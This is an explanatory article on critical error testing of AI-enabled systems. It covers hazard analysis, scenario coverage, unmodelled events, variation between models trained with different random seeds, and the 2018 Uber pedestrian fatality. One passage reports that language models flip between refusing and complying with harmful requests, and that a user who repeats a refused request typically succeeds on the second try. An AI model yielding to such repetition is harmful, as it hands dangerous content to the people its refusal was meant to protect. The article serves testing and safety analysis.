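# Critical error testing of AI-enabled systems and the problem of unmodelled events

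## What is critical error testing, and what does it assume?

Critical error testing checks whether a system makes critical errors, and how often. A critical error is one that can lead to death, serious injury, major loss or the failure of a mission. A car makes a critical error if it does not brake for a person in the road, but not if it displays the wrong song title. A software agent makes one if it deletes records that nobody can restore.

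Standards and research papers use other names for much the same activity, including safety-critical testing, hazard-based testing and critical-scenario testing. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a comparison of methods for self-driving cars, uses the term "critical test methods". The activity is part of safety engineering. According to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the central task of that discipline is to "exhaustively identify all potential harms" a system could cause, judge how severe and how probable each one is, and design the system so that the risk falls below what society will tolerate. Some risk always remains, so an engineer who calls a braking system safe means that its remaining risk is low enough. Tests supply part of the evidence for that judgement.

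An AI-enabled system consists of hardware, ordinary software and people, and at least one of its functions depends on an AI component. An AI component is a part whose behaviour was learned from data rather than written as rules by a programmer. One example of an AI-enabled system is a car that must brake for people on the road. A camera produces images, and a neural network trained on labelled street scenes marks the people in each one. Ordinary code then uses the car's speed and each person's position to predict collisions and applies the brakes if it predicts one. The network is the only AI component, but the critical error is the whole car's failure to brake for a person. At 45 miles per hour, the car covers about 20 metres a second. If the camera takes 30 images a second and the network misses a pedestrian in one of them, the car travels about two-thirds of a metre further before it starts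 braking. If the network misses the same pedestrian for a full second, the car may have no room left to stop.

### From hazard analysis to stopping rule

US regulations contain a test of this kind. In May 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, issued a standard for automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) explains that a car must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and brake by itself at speeds up to 45 miles per hour when it detects one. Carmakers have until September 2029 to comply, but in late November 2026 NHTSA proposed to give them two more years. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes NHTSA's administrator as saying that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected".

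The design of such a test begins with a hazard analysis, in which engineers ask what harm the system could do and trace each harm back to its possible causes. A car might hit a pedestrian because its network missed them or found them too late, or because its brakes were worn. It might also brake hard for no reason and be hit by the car behind. Under ISO 26262, a functional-safety standard for road vehicles, engineers then grade each hazard by the severity of the injury, the probability of the situation and the driver's ability to control it. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) sets out how these grades combine into a level from A to D, with D the strictest. A life-threatening hazard that no driver could control gets a D if the situation is highly probable, but only an A if the engineers judge it very improbable. The test programme therefore depends partly on how common engineers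 judge each situation to be before they run any tests.

The engineers derive scenarios from the hazards. A scenario is a described sequence of conditions and events that testers expose the system to, such as a child stepping out from behind a parked van at dusk, on a dry road, with the car travelling at 25 miles per hour. The scenarios come from the operational design domain, which is the stated set of conditions, such as places, weather and traffic, in which the makers intend the system to work. A domain of city streets needs a far longer list of scenarios than one of dry motorways in daylight. The National Academies regard one version as promising for AI components, in which engineers try to divide the entire domain into an exhaustive catalogue of scenarios and set data and accuracy requirements for each. But a catalogue can contain mistakes. In November 2024, half a year after the American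 braking standard came out, the regulator had to correct an error in the scenario where a pedestrian crosses the road from behind an obstruction (NHTSA, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024).

Each scenario needs a pass criterion and a test oracle, which is the rule or source used to decide whether the behaviour in a test was correct. On a track, the oracle can simply be whether the car touched the dummy. Other criteria require judgement. UN News (2026) reports that the UN regulation on automated driving requires a system to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. A tester applying that criterion must first decide what such a driver would have done. Manufacturers have to make their case through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. However, according to the session record on GlobalAutoRegs, the co-chair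 of the drafting group said the rules rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on safety management, monitoring in service and the safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough.

Testers then set a target for coverage, which is the share of a defined set of conditions, or of a system's internal parts, that the tests have exercised. If testers vary the speed (five values), the pedestrian's path (three), the light (two) and whether something hides the pedestrian (two), there are 5 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 60 combinations, so 60 runs give full coverage. If 60 is too many, testers can use a covering array, a selection in which every pair of values occurs together at least once, which here takes only 15 runs. For program code, a common measure is statement coverage, the share of the program's statements that ran during the tests. All these percentages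 are shares of a set that somebody defined, so testers could cover all 60 combinations without ever testing the system in rain.

A stopping rule sets when testing may end, for instance when the system has passed every scenario and the coverage target is met. The US Air Force has traditionally put a system into service after it passes two stages of testing, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023). Developmental tests check whether an aircraft or weapon meets its technical specification, and one that fails goes back to the engineers. Operational tests check whether it can carry out its mission with representative crews and in conditions as close to combat as possible.

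### Five assumptions

Results from a test track are evidence about the road only if certain things hold:

1. Engineers can list the dangerous conditions.
2. Testers can infer how the system behaves between the points they tested.
3. Testers can recognise a wrong result.
4. The tests resemble use.
5. The system that runs in service is the one that passed the tests.

Listing works best in a closed world, the National Academies' term for an environment that engineers have fully mapped and modelled. A robot arm in a cage operates in something close to a closed world. A city street is an open world, where new kinds of objects and vehicles appear even while a car stays inside its operational design domain.

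Testing is practical because testers can infer what happens between the points they test. If a car stops in time at 30 and at 40 miles per hour, testers infer that it would also stop in time at 35. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that the usual statistical methods for planning tests depend on this kind of inference, because they assume that the response is continuous and that the interpolation error is bounded. Physical machines mostly meet these assumptions. An aircraft's behaviour changes smoothly over most of its range, and testers can use physics to predict where it won't, such as near the speed of sound. For most AI components, no theory predicts where sudden changes will occur.

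To recognise a wrong result, testers need something to compare it with, which for ordinary software is the specification. Kroll and Berzins (2022) explain in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* that a specification states either which output belongs to which input or which rules the program must follow. Verification checks the program against the specification, while validation checks whether the specification captures what people wanted. But for a neural network that detects pedestrians, nobody knows how to specify in terms of pixels when an image contains one. The training examples stand in for the missing specification, and testers compare the network's answers with labels attached by people, who sometimes miss pedestrians too.

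How closely tests resemble use depends partly on the test distribution, which is how often each condition occurs in the tests. Testers looking for critical errors have good reason to depart from everyday frequencies. For example, half of their runs may involve a child behind a parked van, which most drivers rarely encounter. The share of runs the car passes is then a poor guide to its accident rate, unless the testers also know how often each scenario occurs on the road.

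The last assumption holds for a compiled program, which stays the same until somebody changes it. Engineers then do regression testing, which means repeating the old tests. Developers retrain AI components far more often than manufacturers redesign brakes, and some AI components keep learning in service. The Department of Defense therefore wants regression tests of these systems to address worst-case performance as well as average performance.

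### What simple tests can catch in ordinary software

Ordinary software often fits these assumptions well enough that simple tests can prevent many serious failures. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) randomly sampled 198 severe failures that users had reported in Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis, five widely used systems that store or process data across many computers. They studied the reports, logs, code and repairs for each failure, and reproduced 73 of them. They classed 48 of the 198 as catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access to the system or their data.

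In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software mishandled an error that it had explicitly signalled and that need not have been fatal. Software can signal an error by throwing an exception, which interrupts the program and passes control to code called an error handler. Only 25% of the other failures involved bad error handling. Yuan and colleagues concluded that simple tests of the handlers could have exposed the fault in 58% of the catastrophic failures. This includes 35% in which the mistake was trivial: the handler was empty or only wrote a line in a log, it shut down the whole cluster in response to far too broad a class of errors, or it still contained a programmer's "TODO" note. One such note was in a handler that brought down a production cluster of 4,000 machines. In the remaining 23%, the handler was so wrong that any test that ran its statements would have triggered the failure.

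This kind of software is easier to test because its programmers have already listed many of the dangerous conditions. Each error handler corresponds to an error that somebody foresaw, so a tester can go through the handlers one at a time and work out an input that triggers each. Yuan and colleagues found that 98% of the failures would appear on three machines or fewer, and that 74% would appear every time the right events came in the right order. None depended on the contents of a user's data, so a test with one file can stand in for tests with millions of others.

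The 58% figure measures what tests could have caught, but every failure in the sample had escaped the developers' own tests, which included deliberately injected errors. The sample also leaves out errors that the handlers dealt with correctly. Ordinary software, too, meets events that its developers did not anticipate, and 34% of the catastrophic failures came from complex faults in error handling in such situations. In one of them, a single computer with corrupted memory reported that almost every block of data it read was damaged. HDFS accepted the reports without checking the stored copies and marked the blocks as permanently lost for every user.

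### A wrong answer and no error signal

If the camera cable in the braking car comes loose, the software can detect the missing signal, and a tester can unplug the cable and watch what the car does. But if the network fails to detect a pedestrian in an image, its output looks the same as it would for an empty road. No exception occurs, and the braking code receives a valid list with no people on it, so it correctly does not brake. Testing may have reached 100% statement coverage, and there is no faulty handler for a tester to find.

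Yuan and colleagues counted 44 failures in which the software gave an incorrect result, and only one of them was catastrophic. The share is low partly because they count a failure as catastrophic only if it cuts off most users, which a wrong answer from a database seldom does. In the car, the wrong answer may itself be the critical error. Lohn makes a related point about automatic braking. With ordinary software, designers decide in advance how the vehicle will respond to its radar and speed readings, and reviewers can find those decisions in the code. With an AI component, the response to a given input is worked out only when the input arrives, after testing and certification are over.

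Many networks attach a score to each answer, and engineers can treat a low score as a warning. This works to the extent that the scores are calibrated, meaning that answers with a score of 0.99 are right 99% of the time. Engineers can check calibration on data they have, but they can be much less sure of it for unfamiliar kinds of input. The National Academies note that current methods cannot easily determine whether the training data covers a new input well.

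### Rare events, unmodelled events and unfamiliar inputs

Discussions of AI failures often mix up several meanings of "unusual". A rare event is included in the testers' description but happens too seldom to appear in most test samples. An example might be a person lying in an unlit road at night. Testers who have thought of this event can stage it as often as they like and try to estimate how often it happens.

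An unmodelled event is an event or condition missing from the test designers' description of the world or of the system. Because it is not on their list of scenarios, testers cannot use the list to estimate its frequency or to produce it deliberately. Drives on public roads may encounter it by chance. Examples are hard to give, because an event is no longer unmodelled for a test designer who reads about it and adds it to the list. The National Academies describe a similar paradox in the data for novelty detectors, components that should raise an alarm at unfamiliar inputs: engineers who collect novel inputs will usually want to train on them, after which the inputs are no longer novel.

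An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the AI component's training data. It differs from an unmodelled event, which is one missing from the testers' list, because the training data and the list may not match. If the list includes snow but the network has trained only on images from a warm city, snow is modelled but out-of-distribution. Conversely, the training images may contain thousands of people on electric scooters, while the scenario list has only people on foot. The network will probably detect a scooter rider, but nobody has checked whether the braking code allows for a person who crosses the road at 15 miles per hour.

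Errors can also become more frequent without any new kind of event. Learning algorithms tend to trade more errors on rare cases for fewer on common ones, so the error rate climbs if the rare cases become common. The National Academies say that this often happens when medical imaging systems are trained on data from a university hospital and then installed in a hospital with a very different mix of patients, such as military veterans or people from rural areas. It can happen even if the testers had listed every condition those patients have. The remedy is to collect more examples of the neglected cases and test on them separately. This is of little use against an unmodelled event, because engineers can't collect examples of something they can't yet describe.

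## Why do AI-enabled systems meet events that no test scenario describes?

Test scenarios miss events for two reasons. First, test designers don't think of everything that can happen outside the system, which is also true for systems without AI. Second, nobody knows for certain which differences between two situations will change an AI component's output. For example, a shift in lighting that no engineer would bother to write down can greatly change the output of a neural network.

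### New objects, new places and coincidences

Marron, Limonad and colleagues (2020), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, argue that developers of autonomous systems, such as self-driving cars and hospital delivery robots, can never predict every event that their systems will meet. They give five reasons:

1. People will invent new objects after a system goes into service, and its owners may not install the updates that would help it deal with them.
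2. Developers leave out some unlikely events to save time and money, and count on people nearby to help.
3. A successful product will end up in places that its developers do not know.
4. A rich environment contains so many people, machines and conditions that no tool can analyse all their combinations.
5. Attackers look for the situations that the developers did not prepare for.

Some of these gaps are easier to plan for than others. A developer who considered an unlikely event but left it out to stay within budget could add it back with more money. Combinations are different, since a child, a parked van and a low sun may each be on the list without the case where all three occur together. New inventions, unfamiliar places and attackers are harder to plan for, because a developer can't learn what somebody will invent in five years by spending more.

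The argument makes it very plausible that any list of test scenarios for an open world stays incomplete, but it does not show how incomplete. Marron and colleagues offer no data on how often deployed systems meet unpredicted events, and a car that meets one every week poses a very different problem from a car that meets one in its lifetime. Their argument also applies to robots that follow handwritten rules, and to people. The paper opens with a picture of Japanese motorists in 2011 turning round in the road as a tsunami approaches, something few of them can have practised.

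Marron and colleagues also propose defining an object, event or state as unexpected for a given system if the system either has no representation of that kind of thing, or has one but cannot match the thing to it at the time. A person carrying a mattress across the road could be unexpected in the second way. The car has a category for pedestrians and the testers have a scenario for them, but the network may not recognise this person as a pedestrian. By this definition, unexpected events include some that are on the testers' list as well as many that are not.

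### Can a narrow domain close the list?

One reply is that engineers should shrink the operational design domain until they can describe nearly all of it. This works for many machines. As the Department of Defense points out in its February 2025 guidebook, engineers can state an aircraft's limits as ranges of altitude and cruising speed, plus the permissible weather. For an artillery piece, they need little more than the minimum and maximum range, the precision and the rate of fire.

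Some of the examples that Marron and colleagues use come from a fairly narrow domain, the yard of an industrial plant, where a driverless vehicle makes deliveries. In one, a large unknown object blocks the vehicle's route. It may be an empty cardboard box blown there by the wind, or it may be something the vehicle should not touch. In another, nobody is at the destination to receive the delivery. Both events can happen without a new invention or a move to a foreign country. Even where narrowing the domain does not prevent an unmodelled event, it can make the event less dangerous. A slow vehicle in a yard can usually stop at once and wait, which a car on a motorway can't do safely.

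Users also operate systems outside the domain that the engineers described. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb that engineers designed for fixed targets such as buildings. Operators later worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it. The guidebook anticipates similar unplanned uses of autonomous systems. An army might send a ground vehicle built for American roads to Britain, where traffic drives on the left, or to places where the roads have no markings.

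The reply therefore holds to the extent that somebody controls both what enters the domain and where the system goes. The owner of a caged robot arm controls both. The owner of a factory yard controls where a vehicle goes and some of what it meets. A carmaker controls very little of what happens on a city street.

### Twenty factors, and one that nobody wrote down

Suppose engineers describe the domain of the braking car with 20 factors, such as rainfall, the angle of the sun and the pedestrian's speed, and allow each factor five values. That gives 5^20, or about 95 trillion, combinations. A simulator would need about three million years to try them all at one run a second, and about three years at a million runs a second.

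Twenty factors is a modest number, because the Department of Defense lists ten for the weather alone, from temperature to visibility. At five values each, those ten give nearly ten million combinations. The department estimates that the conditions and scenarios an autonomous system may encounter could easily number in the billions to trillions.

Exhaustive testing is less necessary than these figures suggest. Some combinations, such as heavy snow at 35 degrees Celsius, cannot occur, and in many others most of the factors do not affect the outcome. Testers can also choose a much smaller set of runs, for instance with the covering arrays described earlier.

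But neither brute force nor clever selection helps with a factor that is missing from the description. Suppose that reflective clothing affects the network, but nobody has listed clothing as a factor, and the simulator's programmer has given the pedestrian a plain dark coat. Even if the testers run all 9.5 × 10^13 combinations, the pedestrian wears that coat in every one. With five kinds of clothing, the true total is 5^21, or about 4.8 × 10^14, so the testers have covered only one-fifth of the combinations, although their coverage figure is 100%. The car could fail in all the others, and no run would have revealed it.

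Physical tests are a little better in this respect because conditions that nobody listed vary by accident, such as when a cloud passes or dust settles on the camera. Testers may then see a failure they had not planned to look for, although they may struggle to work out its cause.

### Five properties of AI components

A brake that uses only a radar's distance reading cannot react to the colour of a coat. Engineers can leave colour out of the tests because they know which quantities the brake uses and how. They usually do not know this about a neural network. According to the Department of Defense, comprehensive testing of a system with very many possible states requires testers to describe the range of conditions in which it will operate, interpolate between the points they test and extrapolate beyond them. The February guidebook concludes that this is no longer feasible for many AI components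 and names five obstacles.

The guidebook begins with unpredictable outputs. Testers can usually learn how a component will respond only by running it, and its errors tend not to follow a statistical distribution that would help predict when they will occur or how large they will be. Language models often add deliberate randomness by drawing each word according to its probability, and a setting called temperature controls how often they pick less likely words. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) examined whether language models refuse harmful requests consistently, and found that their decisions flipped between refusing and complying at an average rate of 7.8% at temperature 0, the most stable setting, and 19.4% at temperature 1.0. Testers normally infer from a passed scenario that the system will pass similar ones, but when outputs vary like this, a single pass is weak evidence even that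 the system will pass the same scenario again.

Unpredictability also undermines the assumption that engineers can list the dangerous conditions, because people use generative models for tasks the models were not trained to do. The Department of Defense notes that ChatGPT's ability to write computer programs somewhat surprised its developers. Until test designers knew the model could write programs, they could hardly have written scenarios in which it wrote dangerous ones.

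The second factor is sensitivity to small changes in input. A network may receive a photograph as a million or more numbers, and tiny changes to many of them can add up to a large change in the output. As a result, failures can be scattered through the middle of the operating range, not just at the edges where engineers would look for them. Testers therefore cannot infer from runs at 30 and 40 miles per hour that the car will stop at 35. Failures also become hard to reproduce. When testers repeat a run on a track, the light has changed and the dummy stands a centimetre to the left, so the network receives a different image. If the car now stops, they cannot tell whether an engineer's repair worked or the failure now occurs under different conditions.

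Complexity and opacity make it hard to see why a component gives a particular answer. The Department of Defense describes a hypothetical vision component that triggers a stop whenever it detects a certain shade of red, whatever the object's shape. On a track where the only red objects are stop signs, a car using this component would pass every run. Testers assume that they can recognise a wrong result, but these runs would produce no wrong results to reveal the faulty rule.

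*Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a study for the US Institute for Defense Analyses, concludes that testers cannot draw inferences about untested scenarios when a system is a black box. It adds that some of this opacity is commercial. Several systems that testers could have understood had already become black boxes to them because suppliers kept the decision software secret.

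The fourth factor is the number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Engineers can describe a car's stopping distance, once the brakes are on, as v²/2a, where v is the speed and a is the deceleration. This formula has one unknown parameter, a, so a few test stops are enough to estimate a and predict the distance at other speeds. According to the February guidebook, computer-vision models have up to hundreds of millions of parameters, and some language models have billions. These parameters generally have no straightforward meaning like "deceleration", and no practicable number of tests could determine them all. Testers again lose the basis for inferring how the system behaves between tested points. Statement coverage does not help either, because in many networks, processing a single photograph runs almost all of the program's statements.

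Finally, the component's behaviour depends on its training data in complicated ways. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a test of two 3D object detectors on driving images with simulated snow. They scored only 2% and 3% on mean average precision, a combined measure of how well they find and place objects, where 100% is perfect. Snow belongs on any scenario list, but developers commonly test a component on examples set aside from the collection they train it on. If that collection contains no snow, the test contains none either, and nobody notices that the test differs from the conditions of use.

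Large models trained on broad datasets are less exposed to this problem, but they still face it. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that, without further training, such models could barely make accurate predictions on Camelyon17, a specialised dataset of tissue images.

The guidebook presents these factors as the consensus of professional testers and does not measure how much each contributes. The factors also overlap, since a network is opaque partly because it has very many parameters. Experiments have most directly studied the relation between parameters and training data.

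### Equal scores, different behaviour

When a model has many parameters and limited data, many different parameter settings may fit the data equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Training usually starts from random parameter values and takes the examples in random order, both determined by a number called the random seed. Developers then score the finished model on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but is not used in training. A training process is underspecified if it can produce many different models with equally good held-out scores.

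An epidemic model with only two unknown parameters shows how this happens. In a population of N people, the number infected, I, changes each day by βSI/N − I/D, where S is the number still susceptible, β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. At the start almost everybody is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. We can estimate this difference from early case counts, but not β or D separately.

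An epidemic model with a transmission rate β of 0.8 a day and an infectious period D of 2 days has an early growth rate of 0.3 a day, and so does one with a β of 0.35 and a D of 20. The two versions fit the first weeks equally well, but the share of people infected at the peak, 1 − (1 + ln βD)/βD, is about 8% in the first and 58% in the second. In a simulation, D'Amour and colleagues found fits that matched the early data identically but predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart. The value of D at which the fitting procedure happened to start determined which fit it produced.

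They then looked for the same effect in image recognition. They trained 50 copies of a network called ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, changing only the seed. They also made 30 versions of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger collection, varying only the random choices in its final training on ImageNet. They ran stress tests on all the models, using inputs chosen to probe a particular weakness. Some tests used ImageNet photographs distorted at the strongest setting. Another used ObjectNet, which shows familiar kinds of objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between models in brackets, in percentage points.

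| Test images | ResNet-50 (50 models) | BiT (30 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 models' scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Their scores on ordinary images were of little use in predicting which models would cope best with the distortions. A tester therefore cannot determine from a held-out score how a particular model will behave in conditions missing from the held-out data.

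In the table, pixelation lowered the average ResNet-50's score by about 56 points, while the seed typically changed the result by only two or three, so most of the drop came from a weakness that all 50 models shared. The seed matters more for individual images. Two ResNet-50 models disagreed on 16% of the ordinary photographs and on 51% of those in ObjectNet, although their overall ObjectNet scores were nearly the same. Similarly, two cars could detect the same share of pedestrians but miss different people.

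D'Amour and colleagues found a similar pattern in ten models they trained to find diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They tested the models on a type of camera absent from the training data. The models' results varied more on the new camera than on the standard test, and a statistical check indicated that the smaller number of images from the new camera did not easily explain the difference. Two of the models had almost identical calibration on the familiar cameras but markedly different calibration on the new one. A clinic that treats low scores as warnings could find them less reliable after buying a new camera, and it could not tell from the standard test which models had this problem.

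### What later experiments add

Work from 2025 and 2026 confirms that the seed can matter and helps clarify when. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 models on five kinds of medical image. Each group of 50 differed only in the random starting values of the last layer. In the main experiments, which used 1,000 of the models, all but two had accuracy statistically indistinguishable from that of the best model in their group. Yet the choice of model changed the diagnosis for 1.2% of images in a group that classified blood cells, and for 50% in a group that read breast ultrasounds. These percentages include every image on which even one of the 50 models dissented, so the 50% could give an exaggerated impression of how much the models disagreed. Still, they disagreed on standard test images, with no new camera or distortion.

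The seed can have an even larger effect on resistance to small input changes. For some networks, a program can prove that no change below a given size will alter the network's answer for a particular image. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026), the accuracy of models that read handwritten digits had a standard deviation of only 0.057% across seeds, while the standard deviation of their proven robustness was between 20.5% and 28.9%. A developer could train several models and keep the most robust one, but the paper warns that this amounts to tuning the seed after validation.

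Models can disagree less often when a larger network improves their accuracy. When Lockfisch and colleagues switched to a larger network, accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points on both breast ultrasounds and retinal scans, and the share of images on which all the models agreed rose by 12.8 and 9.9 points respectively. Where the larger network was no more accurate, agreement hardly changed. More agreement is not always safer, because all 50 models sometimes gave the same wrong answer, which comparing them could not reveal.

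Language models also become more consistent with size, at least in some experiments. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small models to add numbers and tested them on longer sums than any in training. At many model sizes, models trained with different random seeds fell into two groups, one that handled the longer sums and one that largely failed. The researchers also reset the last part of an existing language model and retrained it with 80 different seeds. At half a billion parameters, the models again split into two groups on multiple-choice questions, but at 1.5 billion they all scored roughly at the level of random guessing or better.

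*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) reports that training was highly consistent, with a few outliers, across 50 runs of models with up to 410 million parameters. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) reports that the predictions of larger models trained from different seeds became similar again late in training, while those of smaller models never did. Predictions converged faster and more reliably for frequent words than for infrequent ones. If this pattern holds for other tasks, model size will help least with the uncommon inputs that matter most in critical error testing.

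Size alone does not guarantee consistent results, however. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three otherwise identical rounds of further training on a model with 35 billion parameters. Two of the resulting models scored about 76 on average and the third scored 68.7. On logic questions, the scores were 56.2, 54.0 and 35.6. Ordinary tests would have caught this difference, so it is less troubling than a difference between models with equal scores. Three runs are also too few to show how common it is. Training the largest models dozens of times costs too much, so the size of the effect in them is largely unknown.

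### How a system changes its own situation

When a network steers a car, each steering command moves the car and so affects the next image the network receives. A test set of photographs doesn't reproduce this effect, because the photographs stay the same whatever the network outputs. Suppose a network learns to steer from recordings of careful drivers. They stay in the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few images from close to the kerb. A small steering error takes the car towards the kerb, where the images are less like those in the recordings and another error is more likely.

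Assume that a driving network errs on average once in 1,000 steps on familiar images and, as a worst case, that every step after an error is also wrong. A tester who replays 100 recorded images expects 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 wrong steps. In the moving car, the probability that the network has erred by step t is 1 − 0.999^t. Summed over 100 steps, this gives about 4.9 expected wrong steps, nearly 50 times as many. Real cars often recover, so the true figure will usually lie between the two, but testers cannot determine it by replaying recordings. A simulator that responds to the car's movements can help, as long as it also models how other road users react.

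People also adapt. Pedestrians who learn that a certain car always stops may begin to step out in front of it, so an event that was rare during testing becomes common. Porter and colleagues recommend testing autonomous systems and people together, live and in simulation, because their interactions can produce behaviour that nobody expected. Some people adapt maliciously, for example by repeating a harmful request after a language model refuses it. *The Instability of Safety* looked at 454 pairings of a request and a language model in which the model had complied at least once. In the median case, a user could expect to succeed by the second attempt. A tester who asks only once may therefore record a refusal and miss a harmful answer that a user could get by asking again.

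Retraining changes the component itself, and the February guidebook concludes that fixed test configurations are "a thing of the past". Because of underspecification, even retraining on the same data and code with a new seed can produce a model with the same score but new failures, so passing a stress test does not guarantee that the next version will pass.

An AI-enabled system that keeps learning after deployment can change in ways that earlier tests did not cover. This kind of learning is not yet widespread, according to a Department of Defense guidebook, which gives the hypothetical example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. Testers would then have to find out what the vehicle does on brown ground elsewhere, and they might not notice that its behavior had changed. Routine experience can also overwrite what a component had learned about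 rare but important situations. The guidebook gives no measurements of how often either problem occurs.

A component that never changes can also become outdated as the world changes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, lists new dialects, laws, tools and programming interfaces among the changes that language models may face after training. It compares checking the models' robustness to monitoring a moving system, because a certificate describes conditions on the day it was issued.

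## What failures result, and what happened in real cases?

An AI-enabled system can make a critical error while every part of it works as designed. The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a dead sensor. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers systems that have no fault but cannot handle the situation, such as a camera that misses an obstacle in certain light.

Engineers who look only at malfunctions can overlook a serious hazard. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) analysed a car that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. An AI component determines which roads are suitable. If it wrongly accepts one, the driver may let go where somebody still needs to steer. Under ISO 26262, this hazard fell below level A because the driver remains responsible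 for the car, so a company that tested only hazards graded A or higher would have skipped it. The ISO 21448 analysis found that the same mistake could cause severe injuries and needed further work.

Four kinds of failure that need no malfunction have well-documented cases:

1. The AI component puts an unfamiliar object into a class it knows, or switches it between classes.
2. A fallback, meaning what the system does when it judges normal operation unsafe, does harm in a situation its designers did not expect.
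3. Many copies of a system fail together because they share a model and a support service.
4. The inputs change while the system reports nothing wrong.

Some other failures involve people. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) also ask whether operators misuse a system's advice or stop using it.

In each case, the event may have been absent from the designers' description of the world, present but untested, or tested and misjudged.

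### Uber: a pedestrian classified as a vehicle

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a lit road, away from any crosswalk. An Uber employee sat at the wheel to take over if needed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's records. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) notes that the driving system reported no sensor or system failures on that trip.

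Uber's software classed each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its previous positions and from a goal typical of its class. For example, it predicted that a vehicle would continue along its lane. The software assigned no goal to an object classed as "other", so it treated the object as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded the object's previous positions.

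The car first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 107 metres away. It then tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between the next lane and stationary |
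| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

A few successive positions would have shown that the pedestrian was walking across the road. The software kept losing her earlier positions, so until 1.5 seconds before impact it predicted that she would stay out of the car's way.

A correct prediction 2.6 seconds before impact could still have prevented the crash. Uber limited automatic braking to a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, and the deceleration could increase by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. Full braking therefore took 1.4 seconds to reach, and a stop from 44.6 miles per hour took about 42 metres. According to the recorded speeds, the car was still about 50 metres away 2.6 seconds before impact. When the software detected an emergency, 1.2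 seconds before impact, only about 22 metres remained.

Even then the car did not brake hard. Uber was worried about false alarms, so its engineers had made the system wait one second after detecting an emergency, to check the hazard or let the operator take over. After that second, the system would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow down gradually. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

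Volvo's emergency braking might have saved her, but Uber had arranged for it to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies feared that the radars would interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so these results are probably optimistic.

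The NTSB wrote that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software could predict that somebody would cross away from a crosswalk only from their movements, and only while it continuously classified them as a pedestrian. Jaywalking was therefore largely absent from the software's model of the world. However, Uber's training staff used motorised dummies to prepare operators for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers while the system was driving. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

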